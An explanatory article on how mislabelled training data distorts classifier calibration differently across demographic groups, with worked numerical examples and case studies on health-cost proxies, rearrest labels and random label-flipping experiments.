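# How mislabelled training examples distort calibration across demographic groups, and how to trace the distortion to specific labels

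## Label errors, confidence and calibration by group

A classifier is a program that sorts examples into categories, such as scans into "tumour" or "no tumour", or loan applications into "will repay" or "will default". Most classifiers come from supervised learning, which fits a model to many past examples labelled with their categories. People supply many of these labels, by hand or through records kept for other purposes, and some are wrong. Wrong labels make a model less accurate. They also distort its calibration, the match between how confident it is in its answers and how often they are right, and the distortion can differ between men and women or between ethnic groups. In *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics*, Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) found that the distortion was larger for the smallest demographic group in each dataset they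 tested than for the largest.

The true label of an example is the correct one, and the recorded label is the one listed in the dataset. A label error is a recorded label that differs from the true one. Most of what follows concerns yes/no questions, where a label is either positive (the patient has the disease) or negative.

### How training turns labels into scores

Suppose a hospital wants a model that detects heart disease. Each training example pairs facts about a patient, such as age and blood pressure, with a recorded label. For a new patient, the model outputs a score between 0 and 1, which is its estimated probability that the patient is positive. This score is also called the model's confidence. A cut-off then turns the score into a yes/no decision. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan explain in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, that a cut-off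 of 0.5 gives the fewest errors if the scores are the best possible. If a missed case is worse than a false alarm, the best cut-off is lower.

Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the average loss over the training examples as small as possible. The loss is a penalty on a single example, small when the score is close to the recorded label and large when it is far away. Log loss, a common choice, is −ln(s) for a score s when the recorded label is positive and −ln(1 − s) when it is negative. A score of 0.9 therefore gives a loss of 0.11 if the recorded label is positive and 2.30 if it is negative.

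*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) cites the general result that expected log loss reaches its minimum only when the scores equal the actual probabilities of the labels. For example, if a model cannot distinguish between 100 patients, it must give them all the same score, s. If 70 of them have a positive recorded label, the average loss, −[0.7 ln(s) + 0.3 ln(1 − s)], is smallest at s = 0.7. This score matches the probability of a positive recorded label because the loss is calculated only from recorded labels. If all 70 patients were truly ill and a clerk had entered ten of them as healthy, the best score would have been 0.6.

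Models can be poorly calibrated even when their labels are correct, so poor calibration alone is not evidence of bad labels. Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer image classifier's average confidence was well above its accuracy. Their explanation is that once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, more extreme scores still reduce the loss.

### Four patterns of label error

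Two error rates describe the mistakes in a yes/no label. The miss rate is the share of actual positives that the dataset lists as negative, and the false-alarm rate is the share of actual negatives that it lists as positive. The factors these rates depend on matter as much as their size.

A clerk who hits the wrong key on one record in fifty, whatever the record contains, produces uniform flips, so both flip rates are 2% in every group. This pattern is the easiest to simulate, and Adebayo and colleagues used it in their experiments by flipping labels at random.

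Label errors often depend on the true class. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) gives the example of annotators who may label a truck as a car when working from low-resolution pictures. In a dataset labelled for the question "is this a truck?", such mistakes raise the miss rate but don't change the false-alarm rate.

Label errors can also depend on both the class and the group. *On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias* (Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi, 2025) notes that doctors miss heart disease in women more often than in men, and are more likely to give women a mental-health diagnosis instead. A dataset built from those diagnoses therefore has a higher miss rate for women. Differences in error rates between groups are called label bias. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2020) lists other sources, including crowdsourced labels of criminal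 activity and employers' ratings of CVs, which shift with the perceived ethnic origin of the applicant's name.

Finally, label errors can depend on the individual example. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, describe a photograph of a dog that loses contrast until the fur, snout and ears fade and the outline could be that of a black cat. Among pictures of dogs, the low-contrast ones are the most likely to be mislabelled. Islam and colleagues regard this pattern as the more realistic one, but it is hard to model. According to the survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), most methods up to then had assumed that label errors do not depend on the individual example.

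The last two patterns overlap. *Fair-OBNC* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2024) classes group-dependent errors as a kind of feature-dependent error, since group membership is itself a feature of a case. Label bias can also arise without anyone treating the groups differently. If a clinic with an old scanner serves mostly one ethnic group, blurred scans and the label errors they cause will be more common in that group. A single pair of error rates per group would then be too high for the sharp scans and too low for the blurred ones.

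### How common label errors are

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, examined ten widely used datasets of images, text and audio. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and paid workers then reviewed the flagged examples. In the two largest datasets with many flags, they reviewed only a sample. On average at least 3.3% of labels were wrong, ranging from 0.15% for the handwritten digits of MNIST to 10.12% for the sketches of QuickDraw. The rate was 5.83% for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. These are lower bounds, since nobody reviewed the labels the algorithm had not flagged.

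A later review of all 50,000 ImageNet validation images roughly doubled that figure. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel et al., 2026) found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect, including those on the 3.8% of images with no object from any of the 1,000 classes. The annotators also revised class definitions as they worked, so some of the increase may reflect new definitions. Both studies examined data used to test models, and Volkov and colleagues make no claim about ImageNet's training images.

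Published rates of label error need careful reading because the term covers several kinds of mistake. In object detection, annotators draw a box around each object and label its class. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, re-annotated four object detection datasets. In COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, the missing boxes amounted to 44.1% of the original number of boxes, and boxes with the wrong class to only 0.7%. Adebayo and colleagues quote a blog post's estimate that up to 37% of COCO's annotations are erroneous, which should not be read as a rate of wrong classes. All of these rates describe whole datasets, so they don't show how error rates differ between demographic groups.

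### Calibration, calibration by group and group sufficiency

A model is calibrated if its scores agree with the frequency of true positives. Of all the patients with a score of 0.8, about 80% should have the disease. In symbols, with S for the score and Y for the true label (1 or 0):

P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s, for every score s.

Barocas and colleagues warn against reading a calibrated score as an individual's probability. A calibrated score of 80% is the rate of positives among everyone who receives it, and some people with that score may be at far higher risk than others. Calibration also doesn't make a model useful. A model that gives every patient the base rate, meaning the share of positives in the population, is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish sick patients from healthy ones.

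Calibration overall can also hide opposite errors in two groups. Suppose 100 men and 100 women receive a score of 0.7, and 80 of the men and 60 of the women turn out to be positive. The overall frequency is 70%, exactly as it should be, yet the score is too low for the men and too high for the women. Calibration by group rules this out by requiring the match within each group g:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s, for every score s and every group g.

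Group sufficiency is slightly weaker than calibration by group. People with the same score must be equally likely to be positive whatever their group, but that likelihood need not equal the score. For example, if 70% of the men and 70% of the women with a score of 0.9 are positive, the score is too high by the same amount for both groups. Barocas and colleagues prove that when sufficiency holds, the scores can be calibrated by group by adjusting them in the same way for every group. In this example, the adjustment would replace 0.9 with 0.7.

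A calibration curve plots how often examples are actually positive at each score. A calibrated model's curve follows the diagonal. Under group sufficiency, all groups share the same curve, whether or not it follows the diagonal.

### Expected calibration error

Auditors often reduce the curve to a single number, the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the examples into bins of similar scores, measure the distance in each bin between the mean score and the share of positives, and average these distances, weighting each bin by the number of examples in it:

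ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / n) × |yₖ − sₖ|

Here n is the number of examples, nₖ is the number in bin k, yₖ is the share of examples in bin k that are truly positive, and sₖ is the mean score in that bin. The table gives invented figures for two groups of 1,000 people each. The mean scores and the shares of positives are the same in both groups.

| Scores in the bin | Mean score | Share truly positive | Distance | People in group A | People in group B |
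|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 700 | 100 |
| 0.34 to 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.67 to 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 100 | 700 |

For group A the calculation runs:

ECE = 0.7 × 0.00 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.05

For group B it is 0.1 × 0.00 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.30 = 0.23, more than four times as much. The two groups share one calibration curve, so a given score implies the same probability in both. Group B does worse only because a larger share of its members have scores in the range where the model is overconfident.

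Two groups can also have the same ECE but different calibration curves. If scores are 0.1 too high throughout one group and 0.1 too low throughout another, their curves lie on opposite sides of the diagonal, but both groups have an ECE of 0.1 because ECE ignores the direction of the error. Anyone reporting a calibration gap, meaning a difference in calibration between groups, should therefore specify whether they are comparing curves or ECE values. ECE also depends on the choice of bins and on the number of examples in them.

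There are two versions of the ECE formula. Guo and colleagues, who worked on problems with many classes, compare the model's confidence in its predicted class with the share of correct predictions. For yes/no outcomes, Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, compare the mean score with the share of positives, as in the table. The two versions can give different results. For example, if half of a group scores 0.1 and the other half 0.9, and 20% of the low scorers and all of the high scorers are positive, the version based on positives gives an ECE of 0.1. The version based on correct predictions treats a score of 0.1 as 90% confidence in "negative", so everyone falls into one bin. Predictions are correct for 80% of the low scorers and all of the high scorers, so average accuracy is 90%, the same as the confidence, and the ECE is zero.

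Many studies also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the model's score and the true label. It depends on both calibration and how well the model's scores separate positives from negatives, and *An extensive simulation study evaluating the interaction of resampling techniques* (2025) calls it an incomplete measure of calibration on its own.

### Why calibration by group matters, and what it rules out

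Suppose a doctor orders further tests for every patient with a score above 0.3. If that score corresponds to a 30% risk for men but a 45% risk for women, some women miss tests that men at the same risk receive. A doctor who knew this would have reason to treat men and women with the same score differently. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) use this incentive to argue for calibration within each group in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) points out that this condition applies to the score itself and doesn't require a cut-off, so it also suits cases where a person weighs the score against other evidence.

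Kleinberg and colleagues proved that calibration by group is generally incompatible with equal error rates, which they define as equal average scores across groups for actual positives and for actual negatives. All three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly. This is because a calibrated score's average within a group equals that group's base rate p. If x is the average score of the group's actual negatives and y that of its actual positives, then p = p·y + (1 − p)·x. Unless the model predicts perfectly, x and y determine p, so two groups with the same x and y must have the same base rate.

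The theorem concerns average scores. Once a cut-off is applied, error rates can be equal across groups in special cases even when base rates differ. *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* (2022) constructs such a case but describes it as unlikely in practice.

Ordinary training tends to produce models that are calibrated for each group, provided the data contain group membership or features that predict it. Barocas and colleagues trained a standard model to predict income from US census survey data for California, Texas and Florida. Without any adjustment for fairness, the calibration curves for the three largest racial groups, and for men and women, lay close to the diagonal. But these curves compare scores with recorded labels, so if the labels are biased, a model can appear calibrated for every group and still be miscalibrated against the true labels.

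## How wrong labels shift confidence differently in different groups

Training fits a model's scores to the recorded labels, so we can calculate the effect of label errors on those scores from three quantities: the true chance that a patient is positive, the labels' miss rate and their false-alarm rate. Groups can differ in any of the three.

### What a model learns from recorded labels

Take all the patients with identical inputs, and let p be the share of them who are truly positive. One of these patients can have a positive recorded label for two reasons. Either the patient is positive and the label is correct, which has probability p(1 − m), where m is the miss rate, or the patient is negative and the label is a false alarm, which has probability (1 − p)a, where a is the false-alarm rate. A well-fitted model is one whose scores equal the probability of a positive recorded label. It gives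 these patients the score

score = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)a = a + (1 − a − m)p.

The score rises in a straight line from a, when the true chance is 0, to 1 − m, when it is 1, so label errors narrow the range of scores. With a false-alarm rate of 2% and a miss rate of 10%, a patient who is certain to have the disease scores 0.90 and one who is certain not to have it scores 0.02. The score equals the true chance p only when p = a/(a + m), which is about 0.17 here. Scores are too low for patients above that point and too high for patients below it.

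If there are no false alarms, the formula simplifies to (1 − m)p, and every score is too low by the same proportion. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, use this version for people who reoffend without being arrested, but let the miss rate vary from person to person.

The slope of the line, 1 − a − m, measures how much information the labels carry about the truth. If a is 0.3 and m is 0.7, then 30% of positives and 30% of negatives are labelled positive, so the slope is zero and the labels are useless. The rest of this section assumes that a + m is less than 1.

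Real models are not perfectly fitted. In addition to the distortion from wrong labels, a large neural network may be overconfident for the reasons Guo and colleagues gave. The two errors can partly cancel, since overconfidence pushes scores towards 0 and 1 while label errors pull the training target towards the middle.

### Uniform flips change ECE but not group sufficiency

When labels flip at the same rate r in both directions, a and m both equal r, and the formula becomes r + (1 − 2r)p. Subtracting the true chance gives the distortion:

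score − p = r(1 − 2p).

The distortion is zero for a patient whose true chance of having the condition is 0.5, and it grows to r, the fraction of labels flipped, for patients who certainly have or don't have it. Suppose 10% of labels flip. In a group of clear-cut cases, half have a true chance of 0.05 and half 0.95, and the model gives them 0.14 and 0.86. In a group of borderline cases, half have a true chance of 0.40 and half 0.60, and the model gives them 0.42 and 0.58. Measured against the true labels, the ECE is 0.09 for the clear-cut group and 0.02 for the borderline group.

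Group sufficiency still holds, because a score of s corresponds to a true chance of (s − r)/(1 − 2r) in every group. In experiments that flip labels at random, such as those of Adebayo and colleagues, groups can therefore develop different ECE values even though their error rates and calibration curves are the same.

### A worked example with unequal miss rates

Suppose 1,000 patients have identical inputs apart from their group. Group A has 900 of them and group B has 100, and 80% of each group have the disease. Doctors never diagnose it in a healthy patient, but they miss it in 5% of the sick patients in A and 30% of those in B.

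| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 900 | 100 |
| True positives | 720 (80%) | 80 (80%) |
| Positive recorded labels | 684 (76%) | 56 (56%) |
| Score if group is an input | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Score if group is not an input | 0.74 | 0.74 |

A model that takes group as an input learns the recorded frequency in each group. Its scores are 0.04 too low for group A and 0.24 too low for group B. If a doctor orders further tests for everyone who scores above 0.6, all of group A gets them and none of group B does, although the two groups are equally ill.

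A model that doesn't take group as an input must give all 1,000 patients the same score. Of these patients, 740 are labelled positive, so the score is 0.74. Group B's label errors lower group A's score from 0.76 to 0.74, and group A's better labels raise group B's from 0.56 to 0.74. This score is 0.06 too low for both groups.

An auditor who has only the recorded labels would wrongly rank the model with group as an input above the other, because it appears perfectly calibrated for both groups. The other model appears overconfident for B by 0.18, since its score for B is 0.74 but only 56% of B's patients have a positive label. Lowering that score to 0.56 to correct the apparent fault would move it further from the truth.

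Removing group from the inputs helps here because the true chances are equal, but it does not always help. If only half of group B were ill, the recorded frequency in B would be 35%, the shared score would be about 0.72, and B's patients would get scores 0.22 too high. Other inputs, such as a postcode or a hospital, often partly reveal group membership, and B's average score then lies between what it would be with group as an input and what it would be with no information about group.

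### Why ordinary training follows the recorded labels

The example assumed a well-fitted model. In *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018) proved how close a model with low loss must come to that ideal, even if no step in training aims at fairness.

They measure calibration error within groups and the sufficiency gap. Calibration error within groups is the average distance between a person's score and the frequency of positives among members of the same group with that score. This is the ECE without bins. Liu and colleagues call it the calibration gap, although it measures distance from the diagonal, not a difference between groups. The sufficiency gap is the average distance between the frequency of positives among everyone with a given score and the frequency among members of one group with that score.

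Their bound depends on the model's excess risk. This is its average loss over the whole population minus the average loss of the best possible score, where the best possible score may use group membership even if the model cannot. If the loss is the squared difference between score and label, then

calibration error ≤ 4 × √(excess risk),

and for a single group that makes up a share w of the population,

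calibration error in the group ≤ 2 × √(excess risk / w).

The same limits apply to the sufficiency gap, and log loss gives a similar bound with a different constant. For example, an excess risk of 0.0001 caps the overall calibration error at 0.04. The cap is higher for groups that make up a smaller share of the population.

Excess risk has three sources. The training data may be too few to find the best model of the chosen type, that type may be too simple, or the inputs may not reveal group membership when group matters to the prediction. No amount of data removes the last of these. In the worked example, the model without group as an input has an excess risk of

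0.9 × (0.74 − 0.76)² + 0.1 × (0.74 − 0.56)² = 0.0036

on the recorded labels. The bound then allows a calibration error of up to 0.24 overall and 0.38 in group B, against actual values of 0.036 and 0.18. So the bound can be loose, although Liu and colleagues also constructed cases in which calibration error really does shrink only as fast as the square root of the excess risk.

Their experiments were consistent with this. They trained logistic regression, a simple standard model, on data about 48,842 people to predict whether each earned more than $50,000 a year. With all inputs included, the scores were calibrated by gender and by race. Without the group variable, the scores were only slightly less calibrated, and the groups' confidence intervals still overlapped in every tenth of the score range. The sufficiency gap shrank as the researchers added training examples and grew as they removed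 inputs. Liu and colleagues conclude that ordinary training calibrates a model by group if the model type is rich enough, the training sample is large enough and the inputs roughly predict group membership.

The proof does not require correct labels, so it shows that ordinary training tends to calibrate scores to the recorded labels in every group, even when those labels are wrong. Better data collection, richer inputs and longer training reduce excess risk on those labels, but they do not bring the model closer to the truth where the labels are biased. In the worked example, adding group as an input moved group B's score further from the truth.

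### How label bias breaks group sufficiency

Zhang and colleagues worked out the consequences for the true labels. Their main theorem splits a group's sufficiency gap into a part that appears in the recorded labels and a part that does not. The theorem covers any number of classes and uses a matrix of error rates for each group, but for yes/no labels it reduces to simple fractions.

Among people with a given score, let q be the frequency of positive recorded labels in the group of interest and q̄ the frequency in the whole population. Let a and m be the group's error rates, and let ā and m̄ be the averages of those rates over all groups, weighted by group size. Solving the distortion formula for p turns recorded frequencies into true ones:

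true frequency in the group = (q − a) / (1 − a − m)

true frequency in the population = (q̄ − ā) / (1 − ā − m̄)

The difference between these two fractions is the sum of two terms:

posterior shift = (q − q̄) / (1 − a − m)

noise matrix mismatch = (q̄ − a) / (1 − a − m) − (q̄ − ā) / (1 − ā − m̄)

The group's sufficiency gap is the average size of this sum, ignoring its sign, over the members of the group.

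The posterior shift comes from a difference that an auditor can see in the recorded labels. If the share of positive recorded labels among people with a score of 0.7 is lower in group B than overall, q is below q̄. Label errors shrink this difference, and dividing by 1 − a − m corrects for that by enlarging it. The noise matrix mismatch comes from the error rates, so an auditor can't calculate it without knowing them. It can be large even when the groups' calibration curves coincide on the recorded labels.

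The two terms can also cancel, as they do for group B under the model that gives everyone 0.74. For this group, q is 0.56, q̄ is 0.74, m is 0.30 and m̄ is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.075. The posterior shift is (0.56 − 0.74)/0.70 = −0.257, and the mismatch is 0.74/0.70 − 0.74/0.925 = +0.257. The sufficiency gap is zero because the true chance at a score of 0.74 is 0.80 in both groups.

#### The corollary and its exception

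Ordinary training tends to remove the posterior shift, since it favours sufficiency on the recorded labels. Zhang and colleagues therefore consider the case where that shift is exactly zero, and show that any remaining sufficiency gap must come from label bias. So if label error rates are equal across groups, a model that satisfies group sufficiency on the recorded labels also satisfies it on the true ones. An auditor with good reason to believe the rates are equal can safely test sufficiency on the recorded labels.

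If the labels miss true cases at different rates in two groups, the same score usually implies a different true chance in each group. Suppose the labels record 95% of true cases in group A and 70% in group B, with no false positives. Patients in both groups have varied symptoms, and a model is calibrated to the recorded labels in each group. A score of 0.56 then implies a true chance of 0.56/0.95 = 0.59 for a patient in A and 0.56/0.70 = 0.80 for a patient in B. The recorded labels would not show this difference, because 56% of patients with that score would be labelled positive in either group.

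A particular score can still mean the same thing in two groups with different label error rates. If labels flip uniformly at 5% in one group and 20% in the other, the two distortion lines cross at a true chance of 0.5, so a score of 0.5 means the same thing in both. The sufficiency gap would be zero if every score fell at such a crossing point. If the groups have no false alarms and differ only in their miss rates, the lines meet only at a true chance of zero.

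Zhang and colleagues also prove that a group's calibration error on the true labels is at least the difference between its calibration error on the recorded labels and the average distortion from label errors. For group B, that average distortion is 0.24, so a model with a perfect ECE on B's recorded labels must have a true ECE of at least 0.24. The model in the example has an ECE of 0.18 on the recorded labels and a true ECE of 0.06, the lowest the bound allows. When many of a group's labels are wrong, a low ECE on those labels is therefore evidence of poor calibration on the true ones.

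#### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that within each group, the chance of a label error depends only on the true class. Many real errors break this assumption. Suppose half of group B's scans are blurred, and doctors miss 50% of the positives among those but only 10% among the sharp ones. The average miss rate is still 30%. If every patient has a 0.80 chance of being positive, a model that can tell the scans apart gives 0.40 to the blurred ones and 0.72 to the sharp ones. Correcting for the group's average miss rate means dividing both scores by 0.70, which gives 0.57 and 1.03. The score for the blurred scans is still far too low, and the score for the sharp ones is above 1, so it can't be a probability. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the training method they built on the theorem becomes biased in such cases.

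The formula for the whole population also needs a condition that the theorem doesn't list. Averaging the error rates by group size is correct at a given score only if each group's share of the true positives and of the true negatives at that score equals its share of the population. Suppose 90% of the patients with a score of 0.56 are in group A and 10% are in group B. Group B has the higher true chance at this score, so it makes up 13% of the true positives. The theorem's formula gives a sufficiency gap of 0.195 for group B, while a direct count gives 0.189. The error is small here, and the corollary doesn't depend on this step, because the formula for a single group gives all groups the same true frequency if they have the same error rates and the same recorded frequency at each score. When the error rates differ, comparing two groups directly, as with the 0.59 and 0.80 above, avoids the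 problem.

### Health costs in place of illness

The best-documented case is a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained this algorithm's scores, insurance claims and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital (*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, 2019).

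The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the developers had trained the algorithm to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year. Cost was a proxy label, meaning that it stood in for health need, and even accurate bills could be a poor measure of how ill a patient was. Costs are amounts rather than yes/no labels, so the miss rate and false-alarm rate don't apply directly, but the pattern closely matches the worked example.

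The algorithm was well calibrated for costs. At the median score, Black patients later had average costs of $5,147, compared with $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. The algorithm's inputs did not include race, which is consistent with Liu and colleagues' finding that calibration by group doesn't require the group variable if other inputs carry enough of the same information.

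The scores were badly miscalibrated as a measure of illness. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital enrolled patients automatically, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Counts of conditions rely on diagnoses, which can also be biased labels, but laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia at any given score.

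Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost an average of $1,801 less per year than white patients' care, so an accurate prediction of cost would understate illness in Black patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that the gap comes from barriers to access, such as transport and work commitments, as well as distrust and differences in how doctors treat Black patients.

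To measure the effect on enrolment, they simulated swapping healthier White patients above the threshold for sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically enrolled patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. Doctors could also refer patients, but their referrals did little to correct the disparity. Black patients made up 19.2% of patients actually enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of scores.

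In a further experiment, Obermeyer and colleagues isolated the label as the cause by training new models in the same way on the same hospital's data, changing only the label. In the group with the highest predicted risk, 14.1% of patients were Black when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The model of chronic conditions was somewhat less accurate on the original target. Patients in its top 3% accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% under the cost model.

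### Rearrest in place of reoffending

Courts in many US states use risk scores to help decide whom to release before trial. A judge needs to predict whether a person will commit a new crime, but the available label is whether police arrest that person again. Anyone who commits a new crime and isn't arrested is labelled negative when the correct label is positive.

The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS, a risk assessment tool used in Broward County, Florida, had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants than for White ones. Defenders replied that the scores were calibrated for both groups. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that COMPAS is unbiased as a measure of rearrest but biased as a measure of reoffending, because policing affects who gets arrested.

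Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys in which White people were at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, but Black people were more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences. If new arrests followed the same pattern, then under the distortion formula a Black defendant would score more than twice as high as a White defendant with the same true chance of committing a drug offence.

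They then reanalysed the COMPAS data, treating the amount of hidden reoffending as unknown. One scenario assumed that White defendants reoffend as often as the records show Black defendants do, which would mean that 12% of White defendants reoffended without being arrested. Under most assumptions about these hidden reoffenders' scores, the gaps between the groups were larger than in the recorded data. The calculation shows how sensitive the conclusion is to the labels, but it doesn't estimate how many people actually reoffended.

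Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023), in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, tried to make such an estimate for four other tools. They used national surveys of drug use and crime victims to estimate the chance that an offence leads to arrest, by type of offence and by the offender's age, sex and race. They divided the arrests recorded in Harris County, Texas, by that chance to estimate total offences, then distributed the unobserved offences among the people in the county's records. The tools scored Black people 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points higher than White people with similar arrest records, and 4.5 to 11.0 points higher than White people with similar estimated offending.

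The exact figures in that second comparison are uncertain because part of each person's record is synthetic and the arrest rates come from national surveys rather than from Harris County. The direction of the change follows from the estimated arrest rates. Where offences by Black people lead to arrest more often, a Black person and a White person with the same arrest record have, on average, committed different numbers of offences.

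That direction doesn't hold for every crime. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) examined violent incidents with a single offender and a single victim that police in 16 US states reported between 2007 and 2016. Within a state, arrest rates for murder and rape were similar for Black and White offenders. For assault and robbery they were generally higher for White offenders, largely because places with a larger share of Black offenders had lower arrest rates overall. The data leave out crimes that nobody reported to the police, but they show that the group with the higher miss rate can change with the offence. A single correction for all rearrests could therefore make the scores for violent crime worse.

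Adding inputs can also worsen the problem. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) compares two people with the same number of past arrests, only one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person is more likely to be arrested again. But it takes fewer offences to accumulate the same record where policing is heavy, so that person has probably offended less in the past and, if neighbourhood itself has little effect on behaviour, is less likely to offend in future. In that case, adding neighbourhood as an input improves the prediction of arrest but worsens the prediction of crime.

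Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved a general version of this result for models whose prediction changes linearly with the extra input. Leaving that input out improves predictions of the true label if, among people who are alike on the other inputs, it correlates with the recorded label but is either uncorrelated with the true label or correlated with it in the opposite direction. Group membership in the worked example is uncorrelated with the true label and related only to the recorded one. Checking the condition requires some knowledge of the true labels, which auditors usually lack. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had to simulate reoffending in their own test on 25,918 felony arrests.

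### Errors in measurement and annotation

Unlike health costs and rearrests, some labels refer to the right quantity, but people or instruments get it wrong more often in one group. *Bias-Aware Mislabeling Detection via Decoupled Confident Learning* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2025) gives the example of pulse oximeters, finger clips that estimate blood oxygen. These devices overestimate oxygen levels in patients with darker skin, and they fail to detect low oxygen in Black patients at nearly three times the rate in White patients. A model trained to predict low oxygen, with oximeter readings as labels, would learn scores that are too low for Black patients, however well it fitted the readings.

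The figure is not a ratio of miss rates, because calculating miss rates also requires the number of patients in each group who truly have low oxygen. Anyone using a published disparity in the distortion formula needs to check its denominator first.

Human annotators produce the same pattern in text. Li and colleagues cite a study in which hate speech against LGBTQ people was more likely to be labelled "not hateful" than hate speech against other groups. The group here is the target of the message, not its author. A moderation model trained on such labels would score hateful messages about LGBTQ people too low, and a platform that removes messages above a fixed cut-off would leave more of them online.

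Measuring these error rates requires a dataset with the original labels, more reliable labels for the same examples, and each example's group. Li and colleagues found that few datasets have all three, because reliable labels are expensive and organisations are wary of the privacy and liability risks of collecting demographic data.

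## Why groups with few examples are affected most

The distortion formula has no term for group size, so a well-fitted model distorts the scores of two groups equally if they have the same true chances and label error rates, even if one has 200 training examples and the other has 20,000. Yet when Adebayo and colleagues flipped labels at random, calibration error changed more in the smallest groups than in the largest. The formula assumes unlimited data and a model that fits every group well, so the difference could come from having few examples or from sharing one model between groups. It could also come from how the researchers measured the change.

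### The label-flipping experiment

Adebayo and colleagues used six prediction tasks. Four used 2018 US census survey data for California to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, earned more than $25,000, had a job, or had public health insurance. The fifth used 405,032 records to predict whether customers of a large bank would default, and the sixth used 1.82 million online comments to predict whether a comment was toxic. In each dataset, they compared the largest demographic group with the smallest. They grouped the census data by race, the bank data into men and women, and the comments by the gender mentioned.

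They treated the recorded labels as true and set aside 30% of each dataset for testing. They then flipped a chosen percentage of the training labels at random, regardless of class or group, and trained a new model. They measured each group's ECE on the unchanged test set and compared it with the ECE of a model trained on the original labels. The models were logistic regression, gradient-boosted trees (which add up the outputs of many small decision trees) and the neural network ResNet-18. They used the version of ECE that compares confidence in the predicted class with accuracy, so the results concern ECE values and not calibration curves.

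Flipping 5% of the training labels was enough to change the smallest groups' results significantly. In every dataset, ECE changed by a larger percentage in the smallest group than in the largest, and Adebayo and colleagues put the average ratio at 1.5. The neural network was less sensitive to flips than the simpler models. It is unclear which models the average covers, because according to one appendix all the experiments used logistic regression, but another has plots for all three model types.

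A ratio of percentage changes is hard to interpret without the starting values. Suppose label flips raise ECE from 0.03 to 0.06 in a large group and from 0.010 to 0.025 in a small one. The increases are 100% and 150%, a ratio of 1.5, but the small group's ECE rose half as much in absolute terms and is still lower. The ratio can also understate the effect on a small group, because ECE tends to be overestimated in small samples, and a higher starting value makes the same rise a smaller percentage. Anyone repeating the experiment should report each group's ECE before and after the flips.

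The groups also differ in ways other than size. Uniform label flips raise ECE more in a group with more clear-cut cases, and Adebayo and colleagues compared the groups as they occur in the data. To isolate the effect of size, a researcher would have to discard random members of the largest group until it was the same size as the smallest, then repeat the flips.

Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that natural label errors may do less harm than random flips. Zhang and colleagues included four datasets with natural errors, such as a set of comments that annotators disagreed about, but they compared training methods, not group sizes. Their tests with synthetic errors can't show a size effect either, because they cut the larger group down to the size of the smaller one. The evidence that calibration suffers more in small groups therefore comes from synthetic flips.

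### Fewer labels to average over

Uniform flipping corrupts the same proportion of labels in every group on average, but it leaves larger groups with more correct labels. At a flip rate of 10%, a group of 200 keeps about 180 correct labels and a group of 20,000 keeps about 18,000. Adebayo and colleagues conjecture that the largest group still has enough correct labels for a model to learn its pattern. This can still hold under uniform flipping, although they also conjecture that a smaller proportion of that group's labels is corrupted, which uniform flipping doesn't produce.

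Chance also matters more in a small group. If each of n labels flips with probability r, the share that actually flips has a standard deviation of

√(r(1 − r) / n).

If each label independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, the standard deviation of the share of wrong labels is 2.1 percentage points in a group of 200 examples and 0.21 points in a group of 20,000. The actual share will usually lie between 6% and 14% in the small group and between 9.6% and 10.4% in the large one.

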